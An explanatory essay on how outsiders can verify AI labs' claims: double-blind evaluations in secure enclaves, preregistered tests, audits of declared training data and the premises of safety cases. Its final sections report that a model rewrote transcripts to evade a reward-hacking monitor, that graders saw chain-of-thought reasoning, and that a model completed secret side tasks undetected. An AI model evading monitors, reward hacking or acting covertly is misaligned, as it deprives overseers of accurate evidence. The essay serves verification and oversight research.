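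Outsiders cannot tell whether a private test is any good. Some questions may be ambiguous, and some official answers may be wrong. Random sampling can help here too, by checking the evaluator's work. If a beacon picks 100 of the 5,000 committed questions and independent experts find no fault in any of them, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the pool is faulty. The evaluator can no longer use those 100 questions but still has enough for six audits. The institutions planning the NoCherry video benchmark will need something like this for their private test cases.

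Sampling protects unopened questions, but the lab still sees the ones its model has to answer. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way around this. Google DeepMind let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions the company could not see. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to *OpenMined's PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit that wrote the software, neither evaluator could see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute in 2024 used only public material,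 so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. As Trask and colleagues describe the steps, one party starts the enclave and gets no special power over it except to switch it off. The chip then signs a report containing hashes of the software it has loaded. The report must include a random number from each party, which shows that it is new, much as in the treaty proposal by Philippe and colleagues. Anyone can build most of the software from public source code and check that the hashes match. The lab and the evaluator upload the weights and the questions only after this step, and no code runs until both have approved it. Either side may black out parts of its code, but those parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of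 which can send data out of the enclave. At the end, the evaluator receives summary scores.

Both parties have to trust the chip makers to keep their signing keys safe. They also have to trust the chip makers' lowest-level software, which is closed, so nobody outside can rebuild it. A flaw in any layer of the software could also expose the data. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection deliberately. In this pilot, however, Google owned the cloud, and it was also the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. Because one of the two potential colluders was already an interested party, the evaluators depended more heavily on the chip makers than they would have if someone else had run the cloud.

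Even so, an enclave seems the best available way to reuse a private test, because the lab never sees the questions. A lab that learns its score after every attempt could still learn a little about the test over many attempts, so attempts should be limited. Using an enclave also doesn't establish that customers get the same model, or that the model didn't recognize that it was being tested.

### A public test that is still fresh

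A test set can even be public if nobody could have known it when the lab fixed its model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how this could work when a computer program generates the questions. The parties first fix the generator, the model, the grading rules and a method for turning a random number into a set of questions. The number comes from a later lottery result or randomness beacon value. Anyone can then run the generator and get the same questions.

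The lab runs its model on the whole set and reports the grades, and each auditor rechecks only a few. Suppose the lab reports grades for 738 questions and overstates its score by 5 points. At least 5% of the grades must then be false, so an auditor who rechecks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding one. For a margin of one point, the lab would have to grade 18,445 answers and the auditor recheck 299. In general, the lab's work grows with 1/*g*² and the auditor's with 1/*g*, where *g* is the gap between an error the audit should accept and one it should reject. Couteau and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no protocol of this kind can do better.

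This scheme needs two challenges. The beacon's public value determines the questions after the lab has committed to its model, and each auditor chooses which grades to recheck after the lab has committed to them. Couteau and colleagues warn that the public value cannot determine both, because a lab that knew which grades the auditors would recheck could falsify the others.

Any number of auditors can use the same set of questions to check several criteria, such as accuracy and the rate of harmful answers, as long as everyone fixed the criteria beforehand. But if the lab changes its model, it needs a new certificate and, by the reasoning of Luck and colleagues, a new set of questions.

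The main weakness is that generated questions may differ from what people really ask. Couteau and colleagues calculate that if the probability of any event differs by at most 2 points between generated and real questions, a certified overall rate can be off by an extra 2 points, which is tolerable. But for a group that accounts for a tenth of the generated questions, the rate could be off by as much as 50 points. Their protocol does not measure how far generated questions differ from real ones, so somebody has to establish separately that the difference is small. The scheme therefore looks better suited to programming problems than to finding out how a chatbot treats a small group of vulnerable users. For real conversations, the auditor has to collect the full sample itself, which reduces the saving.

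When humans grade the answers, the lab's graders and the auditor's will sometimes disagree in good faith. The protocol then works only if *g* is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree completely on 3% of answers, an audit cannot reliably distinguish error rates less than 6 points apart.

### The rules of the test

Even if the model is fixed and the questions are secret, the lab can still change the rules of the test after seeing the score. If the pass mark is 85% and the model scores 83%, the lab could allow a second attempt at each question, reword the prompt, give the model a calculator or lower the pass mark to 80%. Each of these choices might be defensible if the lab had made it before the test.

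Readers can seldom tell from published results what these choices were or when the evaluator made them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Medicine dealt with a similar problem through preregistration, in which researchers record their method and criteria before they know the results. The idea is spreading to AI, according to a software developer raising money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. NIST's draft AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from January 2026, compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. PREP-Eval, an evaluation protocol published the same year, asks for a timestamped preregistration. But the developer also reports that the preregistration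 field in Reuel and colleagues' database was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This suggests that the practice is rare, though some preregistrations may be recorded elsewhere, since Reuel and colleagues leave much of what happens before a test to separate registries.

The developer's own project, PRML, is a file format for such records. Before a test, the evaluator fills in nine fields, including the metric, the dataset, the pass mark and the random seed. Software hashes the file, and an independent service timestamps the hash. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the file has changed and whether the result meets the pass mark. The developer acknowledges that this proves only that the pass mark came first, and that PRML does not yet have a standard way to connect the file to evidence from the run. A lab could therefore register one test, run a different one and report its result as the registered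 test's.

Demand is also uncertain. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may well be true, and a client who trusts the firm needs nothing more. Outsiders have less information. The developer read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government program that asks participants to disclose their pass marks, and could work out the decision rule in only three.

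Preregistration does not guarantee that people follow the plan. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) hashed each plan and recorded the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps, the public record was made 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is the researchers' own logs. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned to look at no results until all 60 training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended, and the researchers saw outcomes before they corrected an error in one of their files. Both teams disclosed these lapses, and readers can judge them only because they can compare a dated plan with what happened. An auditor could avoid the first problem by withholding the test questions until the timestamp is public.

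A lab can also grind protocols by registering five and reporting the one it passed. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for checking whether an AI research agent needed its own experiments to reach a result. The claimant registers the model, tools, budget, stopping rule and analysis in advance, and other agents then try to reach the same result without the experiments. To deter grinding, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it, which resembles NoCherry's rule of one draw per name. Showing with 95% confidence that the other agents succeed less than 5% of the time takes 59 failures in a row. If the claimant wants five chances and the same overall confidence, each audit gets a fifth of the allowance and needs 90 failures in a row.

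Ning and colleagues used this stricter standard in two trials on real data. In each trial, all 96 attempts failed, which puts the success rate below 4.7% with 99% confidence. However, they ran the trials themselves, and no independent authority held the secret test data or the registrations.

### Tests for models that do not exist yet

An evaluator who preregisters a test of an existing model may already have run it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to rule this out. Researchers may experiment freely with current models, then register their method and a list of eligible future models. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration. The proposal is meant to stop scientists who use language models to analyze data from adjusting the prompt until they get the finding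 they want.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. In the first, a model had to say which of 100 peer reviews an AI had written. All the reviews dated from 2020, so the right answer was none, and the researchers counted it as a false finding if the model flagged at least 3%. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time, so they counted it as a false finding if the model chose that day in at least 53% of pairs. They tested 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of prompts and settings.

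On the peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and settings each produced a false finding, and 17 of those findings disappeared when the next model used the same settings. On the diaries, 32 of 44 disappeared. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered the experiment itself, on March 25, 2026. The next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven settings that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not on Grok 4.20.

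The diary figures are weaker evidence than they look. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, so by chance alone roughly 69% of such findings would disappear at the next attempt. In the experiment, 73% did. A coin is only a rough comparison for a model that can read the diaries, but the 53% threshold is clearly low. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the results in their table reach that. They report that the method also worked with higher thresholds, but those leave fewer cases. The experiment shows that small, accidental advantages seldom carry over to the next model. It provides less evidence about a prompt that strongly biases every model in the same direction.

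A researcher who tries to game the system can get somewhat more false findings through. When Thomas and colleagues imagined one who registers the most promising settings, at least 60% of the false findings still disappeared. If all the eligible models came from one company, at least 50% did, though this is based on few cases. Real effects survived about as well as when the researchers repeated the analysis with the same model. The median wait was only 10.3 days.

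An evaluator who registers a safety test before a lab's next model exists cannot have designed it to make that model look good or bad. The evaluator would have to wait longer for an eligible model, because only that lab's models would qualify. The lab would also have time to study any public part of the test, so the evaluator should publish the rules and keep the questions secret.

### Testing without a plan

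Much of the most useful safety testing is exploratory. Testers notice something odd in one answer, follow it up and find something nobody expected. One could object that a protocol written in advance would prevent this, or would limit testing to known failures.

The objection is right about discovery, but a discovery does not need preregistration. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the transcript shows that the model can do it, however the tester came to try. Similarly, in Ning and colleagues' audits, a single agent that reaches the result under the agreed conditions refutes the claim, but a claim that agents rarely succeed requires a registered number of attempts, all of them failures. A lab that wants to report that its testers found nothing in a safety test therefore needs a plan, because the value of that report depends on how hard they looked.

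A lab can commit in advance to how much effort the testers will make without specifying what they will try. It can fix the number of testers, their hours, their access to the model and when they may stop, and require them to log every session. These commitments should be minimums, because a lab benefits if testers try too little in a test for dangerous abilities. Fixing the exact prompts could also weaken the test, since prompts that worked best on last year's model may fail to show what a new one can do.

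Testers can also explore before registering a test, as in Thomas and colleagues' procedure. Suppose they find that the model gives dangerous advice when a user claims to be a nurse. Their transcripts show that this happens but not how often, because they kept looking where they had already found failures. To estimate the rate, they can write a test for this kind of conversation, commit to the grading rule and draw 738 new examples.

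## Can a declaration of training data be checked by sampling?

A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. An evaluator who suspects this has to ask the lab what it trained on, and usually has to trust the answer. A novelist may likewise want to know whether a model was trained on her books, and a regulator may want to know whether the lab left out papers on making viruses more dangerous, or carried out the safety training it advertises.

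Suppose the lab declares that it trained its model on a list of 100 million documents. It might be claiming that it used these documents, that it did not use a particular other document, that it used nothing besides the list, or that training on the list produced the model it now sells. A commitment to the list helps the auditor check the first two claims. To check the last two, the auditor needs a training transcript, which records the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

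| Claim | With a commitment to the list | With the training transcript as well |
|---|---|---|
| These items were used | The lab can prove that they are on the list | The auditor can test whether the model learned from them |
| This item was not used | The lab can prove that it is not on the list | The answer depends on the next claim |
| Nothing else was used | No evidence | The auditor can repeat parts of the training and look for differences |
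| This data produced this model | No evidence | The auditor can check the chain of checkpoints from the first to the last |

### Proving that a document is not on the list

To prove that a document is on the list, the lab opens its leaf in a Merkle tree. To prove that a document is not on the list, the lab needs a tree in which each document's content determines its place, so that it can show that the place is empty. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree of this kind. The lab computes each place with a secret key, so that its answers do not reveal what else is on the list, and it can prove that the place is correct without revealing the key. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

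These proofs apply only to exact copies. A novel with one comma changed has a different hash, so the lab could truthfully prove that the novelist's file is absent while another edition is on the list. Meiklejohn and colleagues also point out that the commitment does not show that the lab trained on the list at all. The lab could commit to 100 million harmless documents and train on something else.

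### Repeating part of the training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps, each using one batch of data. Anyone who has the weights from one checkpoint, the data used next and the training settings can repeat the steps that followed and check whether they produce the next checkpoint.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed an audit in which the developer puts the data hashes and checkpoints into a hash tree and signs the root, and the auditor then picks some stretches of training to repeat. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) used saved checkpoints to settle who owns a model. The idea was that faking the steps leading up to the final weights would take a thief who has only those weights at least as much work as training a model.

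A lab that wants to hide its data is a different opponent, because it did train the model and may spend a great deal on a false record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined this problem, named it "proof of training data", and ran the experiments that later work builds on. They assume a covert adversary, which lies only if it expects not to be caught. In their protocol, the lab commits to its account by giving the auditor the whole training transcript before the auditor decides which parts of the training to repeat.

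Call the stretch between two checkpoints a segment. The auditor starts from the checkpoint *Wᵢ₋₁*, repeats the training on the declared data, and arrives at weights *Ŵᵢ*. These will not match the lab's checkpoint *Wᵢ* exactly even if the lab is honest, because different chips add long series of numbers in different orders and round them differently. The segment therefore passes if

‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ*‖ / [½(‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ₋₁*‖ + ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wᵢ₋₁*‖)] < ε

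where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two endpoints, and the bottom is the average distance that the two runs traveled. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. An honest segment should pass in nearly every repetition, so the auditor has to set ε above the ordinary hardware noise. If it is too low, honest labs fail, and if it is too high, small lies pass.

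Repeating all the training would be the surest check, but a government that did so would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers use for training. Choi and colleagues therefore repeat only a few segments and check every segment with tests that need less computing power.

### What the model remembers

The cheap tests rely on a pattern that Choi and colleagues believe they were the first to document. Just after a language model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and later it partly forgets it. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. For a text *d* and weights *W*,

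*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*

where the held-out texts are ones that the lab set aside and did not train on. If the declaration is true, *M* should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing *d*. The jump was visible on average in GPT-2 and in three sizes of another model family, Pythia. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker toward the end of training.

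The same measure limits how much declared data the lab can have skipped. An auditor can rank the held-out texts by how much *M* rose during a segment and set a cutoff just above the lowest tenth. If the model trained on the declared texts, far fewer than a tenth of them should fall below that cutoff. If 5% do, the lab can have skipped at most about half of the declared texts, because skipping more would have put more than 5% below the cutoff. In general, the estimated limit is the share of declared texts below the cutoff divided by the share of held-out texts below it.

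Sampling 1% of the texts in each segment is enough for these tests. The auditor computes the loss of each sampled text at two checkpoints, then does the same at one checkpoint for an equal number of held-out texts and an equal number of randomly chosen training texts. This makes four loss calculations per sampled text. Each takes about a third as much compute as training on the text, so the total is 4 × 0.01 / 3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. This figure does not include repeating any segments.

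### A seed that depends on the data

A false transcript might pass all these tests if the lab could find a second, innocent-looking dataset that honestly leads to the same model. Earlier research had shown that this can work when the developer chooses the starting weights or the order of the data. Choi and colleagues take both choices away by computing the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

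Here *H* is a hash function, ‖ now joins strings end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the lab may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public formulas turn *s* into the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of held-out texts. Changing one bit of any document gives a completely different order.

Here too the lab commits before the challenge, with the hash function in place of an auditor. The lab must fix its data before it can know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given document, so it cannot tailor the document to those weights. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the seed with a Merkle tree. The tree that proves which documents are on the list could then also determine the order in which the model saw them.

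The auditor can recompute the seed and compare the starting weights directly. Checking the order of the training data requires a statistical test. If a segment's declared texts were unrelated to what the model saw, about half of them would show a larger jump in *M* than the median text in the whole dataset. The probability that at least 65 of 100 would do so by chance is below one in 500.

A lab could still try many values of *r* to find a seed whose starting point leads to a particular large network. Choi and colleagues argue, but do not fully prove, that this would take far too many attempts. The argument fails for simple linear models, because every starting point leads to nearly the same result.

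### What the GPT-2 experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of false declaration.

| What the lab misreported | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| It joined two training runs and hid the early data of the second | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data declared before it |
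| It made up checkpoints to smooth over such a jump | The memorization test, using 1% of the data. The loss on held-out texts looked normal |
| It skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The memorization test, again using 1% of the data |
| It added undeclared data to one segment | A larger change in the weights than in neighboring segments, and then repeating the segment. The memorization test found nothing |

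The last row matters most to anyone worried about hidden data. The memorization test fails there because the auditor cannot test a text it doesn't know about. Repeating the segment did work, both when the researchers had added 50% more web text and when they had added only 5% code from GitHub. It also revealed an addition of one part in 32 in a smaller Pythia model. In that model, however, the change in the weights stood out only when the data was added in the middle of training, so an auditor would have had less reason to pick the right segment if the data was added at the beginning or end.

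Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The methods cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, which may take very little data. They can also miss small direct changes to the weights, and a lab might be able to hide added data by misreporting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

This makes the second claim in the table, that the lab did not use a certain item, the hardest to check. If the novelist's book is not on the list, the lab could only have used it as an undeclared addition. To detect it, the auditor would have to pick the segment in which the book was used and then distinguish the effect of such a tiny addition from hardware noise.

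### Two bad segments out of eighteen

Suppose the lab put undeclared data into 2 of the 18 segments, too little to make the weights jump but enough for a repetition to reveal. The auditor repeats 3 segments at random. The chance of choosing at least one of the two is

*P* = 1 − C(16, 3) / C(18, 3) = 1 − 560/816 = 0.31

The lab therefore escapes detection more than two times in three, even though the auditor has spent a sixth of what the original training cost. To have a 95% chance of catching the lab, the auditor would need to repeat 14 of the 18 segments, which is most of the training.

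More frequent checkpoints can greatly reduce how much training the auditor has to repeat. With one every 10 steps, the run has 1,800 segments, and data spread throughout the same two stretches would affect 200 of them. The auditor then needs to repeat only 26 random segments, or 1.4% of the training, for a 95% chance of finding the data. But storing 1,800 copies of even this small model takes about 900 gigabytes. And if the lab packed its extra data into 2 of the short segments, 26 repetitions would find it only 3% of the time.

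Berghoff warned that the developer can also misstate the number of steps. A segment that supposedly took 1,000 steps may have taken many more, all on undeclared data, so a few bad segments can hide a large amount of data. An auditor can choose the segments where the weights or the model's performance changed most, but the developer may be able to spread the change over neighboring checkpoints. Choi and colleagues' protocol repeats some random segments as well as the suspicious ones.

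### A better tolerance

Long segments save storage but make the final comparison less precise, because rounding errors build up even in honest training and the auditor has to tolerate larger differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much cheating this tolerance allows. In their scenario, a company pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the company's data. The provider first publishes Merkle roots for its checkpoints and final model. A randomness beacon or the hash of a new blockchain entry then determines which segments a committee will repeat.

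The researchers let a dishonest provider push the model toward wrong answers on 100 chosen examples as hard as the tolerance allowed. When the tolerance was a distance between weights and there was a checkpoint at every step, the provider changed none of the answers of the language model Qwen3-4B. It changed 31% of them when checkpoints were 400 steps apart and all of them when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. For an image classifier, it succeeded 60% of the time even with a checkpoint at every step.

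Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead. A gradient is a measure of how a batch of data would change each weight. The committee computes it twice on the same batch, once at its own endpoint and once at the provider's, and checks the difference between the two against the differences that honest repetitions produced on ten types of chip. Under this test, the provider changed none of the answers at any segment length up to 2,000 steps. Honest segments failed at most 1.1% of the time, when the researchers reused a tolerance from one dataset on another.

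The examples were those where the model was already closest to changing its answer, so the success rates probably exaggerate how often a provider could change an arbitrary answer. These were also fine-tuning runs, and the noise in a full training run may behave differently. But the 1,000-step segments of the GPT-2 experiments are long by this standard, and an auditor who used them today should want a better tolerance than a distance between weights. A better tolerance only helps with segments that someone repeats. Su and colleagues recommend repeating 5% or 10% of the segments, and with a committee of five, repeating 5% adds about 14% to the computation.

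### Checking every step as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that avoids the choice between long segments and huge storage. Software runs alongside the training and, at every step, records a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. A random number computed from this record then determines whether the software must repeat the step immediately, which happens about 1% of the time. The lab cannot know which steps will be repeated until it has committed to their results, and it never has to store thousands of checkpoints.

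This made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, and it detected undeclared data that a memorization test missed. The record also contains hashes of short overlapping passages, so an auditor can search for a single paragraph as well as a whole file. That would help the novelist if the training data contained a different edition of the book.

The chance of detection depends on how many training steps the hidden data affected. If the software repeats 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of catching hidden data that affected 299 steps, but only about a 10% chance if the data affected 10. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of hidden data large enough to corrupt a model, but they spread that data evenly over the run. The same data would be much harder to catch if it were concentrated in a few steps.

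To prevent grinding, they allow only one attempt per registered run and count an abandoned run as a failure, much as NoCherry does. This could penalize honest labs, since large training runs often crash.

The main weakness is that the checking software runs on the lab's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the software's code and assume that the lab cannot forge its output or change the software unnoticed. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have set up, where cheating would gain a lab little. It is harder to accept for a large company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

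### Who gets to see the data?

The protocol by Choi and colleagues gives the auditor the lab's data, code and weights, which are what the lab most wants to keep secret. They suggest that the lab could instead hand over only hashes and bring the full files to a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same arrangement for treaties, where the operator of a data center sends its training transcript to another data center that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted cluster. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer commits to its data and weights and later answers auditors' questions about them with zero-knowledge proofs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer also commits beforehand.

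The auditor also needs suitable hardware. If a lab trained its model on chips that nobody else has, the auditor may be unable to repeat even one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab could then repeat the segment itself, saving checkpoints more often, and the auditor could pick a shorter segment within it. They would continue this way until the segment is short enough to check on other hardware.

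### Data that the model writes itself

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The training data are the model's own attempts, which don't exist when training begins, so the lab cannot hash them to obtain a seed. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

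The method has a version for data that arrive in installments, in which the lab computes a new seed for each installment before training on it. This works if each installment is large enough that the lab cannot try every possible order. It suits a lab that trains first on general web text and then on a smaller set of carefully chosen documents. Reinforcement learning is a poor fit because the model may use a fresh set of attempts for only a step or two before it writes new ones. The order within a single step makes essentially no difference, and the statistical test can only identify which segment a text belonged to, so the lab would have to save at least two checkpoints for every set of attempts.

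The seed can protect a declaration about the text a model first learned from, but not one about its reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for current models, because reinforcement learning gave them much of their skill at mathematics, programming and working as agents, and did the most to shape how they pursue goals.

If the lab logs every attempt and its score, an auditor can still repeat a segment of training from the log. That shows that the logged attempts lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the model wrote them. If the lab also commits to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds before training, the auditor could check who wrote the attempts by having a saved checkpoint try some of the tasks again. Hardware noise would make this less exact than repeating a training step, because one different word early in an attempt can change everything after it. The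 auditor could instead calculate how likely the checkpoint was to produce the logged attempt, and be suspicious if it was very unlikely. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme against a lab that is trying to deceive the auditor.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California has required a similar high-level summary for generative AI since January 2026.

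These summaries describe sources, not individual documents. For web text, the EU template has most companies list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each. A novelist whose work appeared on a small website would not learn from even an accurate summary whether it was used. The summaries also involve no commitment or challenge. According to the Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should monitor whether developers meet the requirement without assessing the training data work by work for copyright.

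A lab could combine the two approaches by publishing, along with its summary, the root of a Merkle tree over the full list of documents and their sources. If an auditor opened 299 random documents and found that every one came from the stated source, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the sources were wrong. The lab would reveal only those 299 documents, and only to the auditor. It could still have trained on documents that are not on the list, but it could no longer rewrite the list after a lawsuit begins.

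## Which premises of a safety case can be committed and sampled?

A lab may offer many pieces of evidence that a model is safe, including a declaration of its training data. Labs have begun to combine such evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each argument is a tree with a claim at the top, such as that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Premises support the claim, and further premises support those, down to evidence that somebody can look up or measure.

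Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 has this structure. The first claim is about what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training. The second is about what Anthropic found when it tested the model's alignment, and the third is about whether the model could have undermined those tests. Each divides into smaller claims, such as the claim under the second that training had done little to contaminate the tests.

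In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar document, an alignment risk update, for a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview. One branch of its argument, much simplified, looks like this:

- The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior.
  - If it were seriously misaligned, Anthropic would probably have noticed.
    - Monitoring during training catches most bad behavior. (In a test, it caught about 90% of reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly.)
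    - The model is bad at keeping secrets. (It seldom completes a secret side task undetected.)
    - Training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. (The graders did not see what it wrote while reasoning.)

The last piece of evidence turned out to be partly false, and Anthropic reported this in the same document.

### What a lab can fix

A lab can commit to every piece of evidence at the bottom of a safety case's argument tree, but random checks are more useful for some premises than others.

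| Premise | What the lab commits to | What a random check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Graders did not see the model's reasoning | Every training episode, with the graders' inputs | A limit on how often graders saw it |
| Monitoring catches about 90% of reward hacks | The monitor and the test transcripts | Whether the monitor gives the same results again |
| No training task rewards seeking power | All the tasks, with Anthropic's scores for them | How often outside reviewers would score a task differently |
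| Earlier models trained in similar ways were not coherently misaligned | The text of the argument | Nothing about whether the new model will be similar |

For the third premise, Anthropic scored its training tasks and then read the highest-scoring ones by hand. A random sample would also include low-scoring tasks, so it could reveal scoring mistakes that Anthropic's review would miss.

The second premise depends heavily on which reward hacks are in the test. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts to avoid detection, giving it up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. The monitoring then missed about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. An auditor can confirm the 90% figure by rerunning the monitor on a random sample, but this does not show that the test is fair.

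The lab can also commit to the argument itself and to the conditions under which it would withdraw the claim. Much of this is already public. For example, Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change its assessment, and anyone can save a dated copy. A commitment is more useful for redacted passages, several of which Anthropic removed from the update to protect intellectual property. If Anthropic committed to the full text, an auditor could later check what those passages contained when Anthropic relied on them.

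Fixing a condition doesn't oblige the lab to act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later, longer report from August, notes that Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds. The one for biological weapons is now based only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change a threshold or find a way around it if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. A commitment would at least make it obvious that the rule had changed, and when.

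### When one premise fails

An auditor should not sample premises the way they would sample transcripts. If one of a case's 40 premises is false and the auditor checks ten at random, there is only a one in four chance of checking the false one. Premises also differ in importance, because the top claim may still hold without some of them but not without others.

Suppose there are two arguments for the top claim, either of which would be enough. The first needs three premises and the second needs two, and every premise has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The first argument then fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, and the second with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. Both fail only 1.4% of the time. But if the two arguments have one premise in common, the chance that both fail is

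0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²) × 0.05 = 5.5%

This is almost four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared premise.

Anthropic's August report relies on the premise that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. An auditor should therefore check every premise whose failure could invalidate the top claim, and randomly sample the episodes or transcripts relevant to each one.

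All the premises can also be true and still not support the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Opening random records would not have revealed this, because someone had to read the argument and judge it.

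### Tests that anyone can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed in August 2026 that outsiders be able to replay the tests behind a safety case. Tang objects that nobody outside the lab can confirm that the lab tested the same system it sells, or that its transcripts are complete. A model may also change from one day to the next under the same name.

Tang suggests three steps. First, the lab publishes a hash with each version it deploys and makes it possible to run that version deterministically. Second, it runs its safety tests in a secure enclave, which permanently records the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. Third, it puts an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, under a release schedule fixed in advance. For example, the copy could be released once publicly available models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the lab tracks.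 After the release, anyone could check the hash and repeat the tests.

This would expose a lab that had edited its transcripts or tested a different model. It needs no random sample because everyone can eventually check everything. However, the public may get the proof only when the model is obsolete. The prospect of exposure could still deter a covert adversary, but probably less than an audit next month would. To prevent grinding, the lab would also have to register each run in advance.

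A more basic limitation is that Tang's record begins after training ends, so even a perfect replay of every safety test would not show whether graders saw the model's reasoning during training.

### Reasoning that graders were not supposed to see

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Labs monitor this text because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. But if graders can see the text too, training may reward reasoning that looks good. The model could then learn to cheat without writing down its plan.

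*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI has relied partly on the chain of thought to monitor its models. The premise that graders did not see the chain of thought is therefore worth checking, and it turned out to be false at two leading labs.

In the April update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much it had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete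 a secret side task without being caught, Mythos Preview's success rate in transcripts with long reasoning was 3.8%, up from about zero for earlier models.

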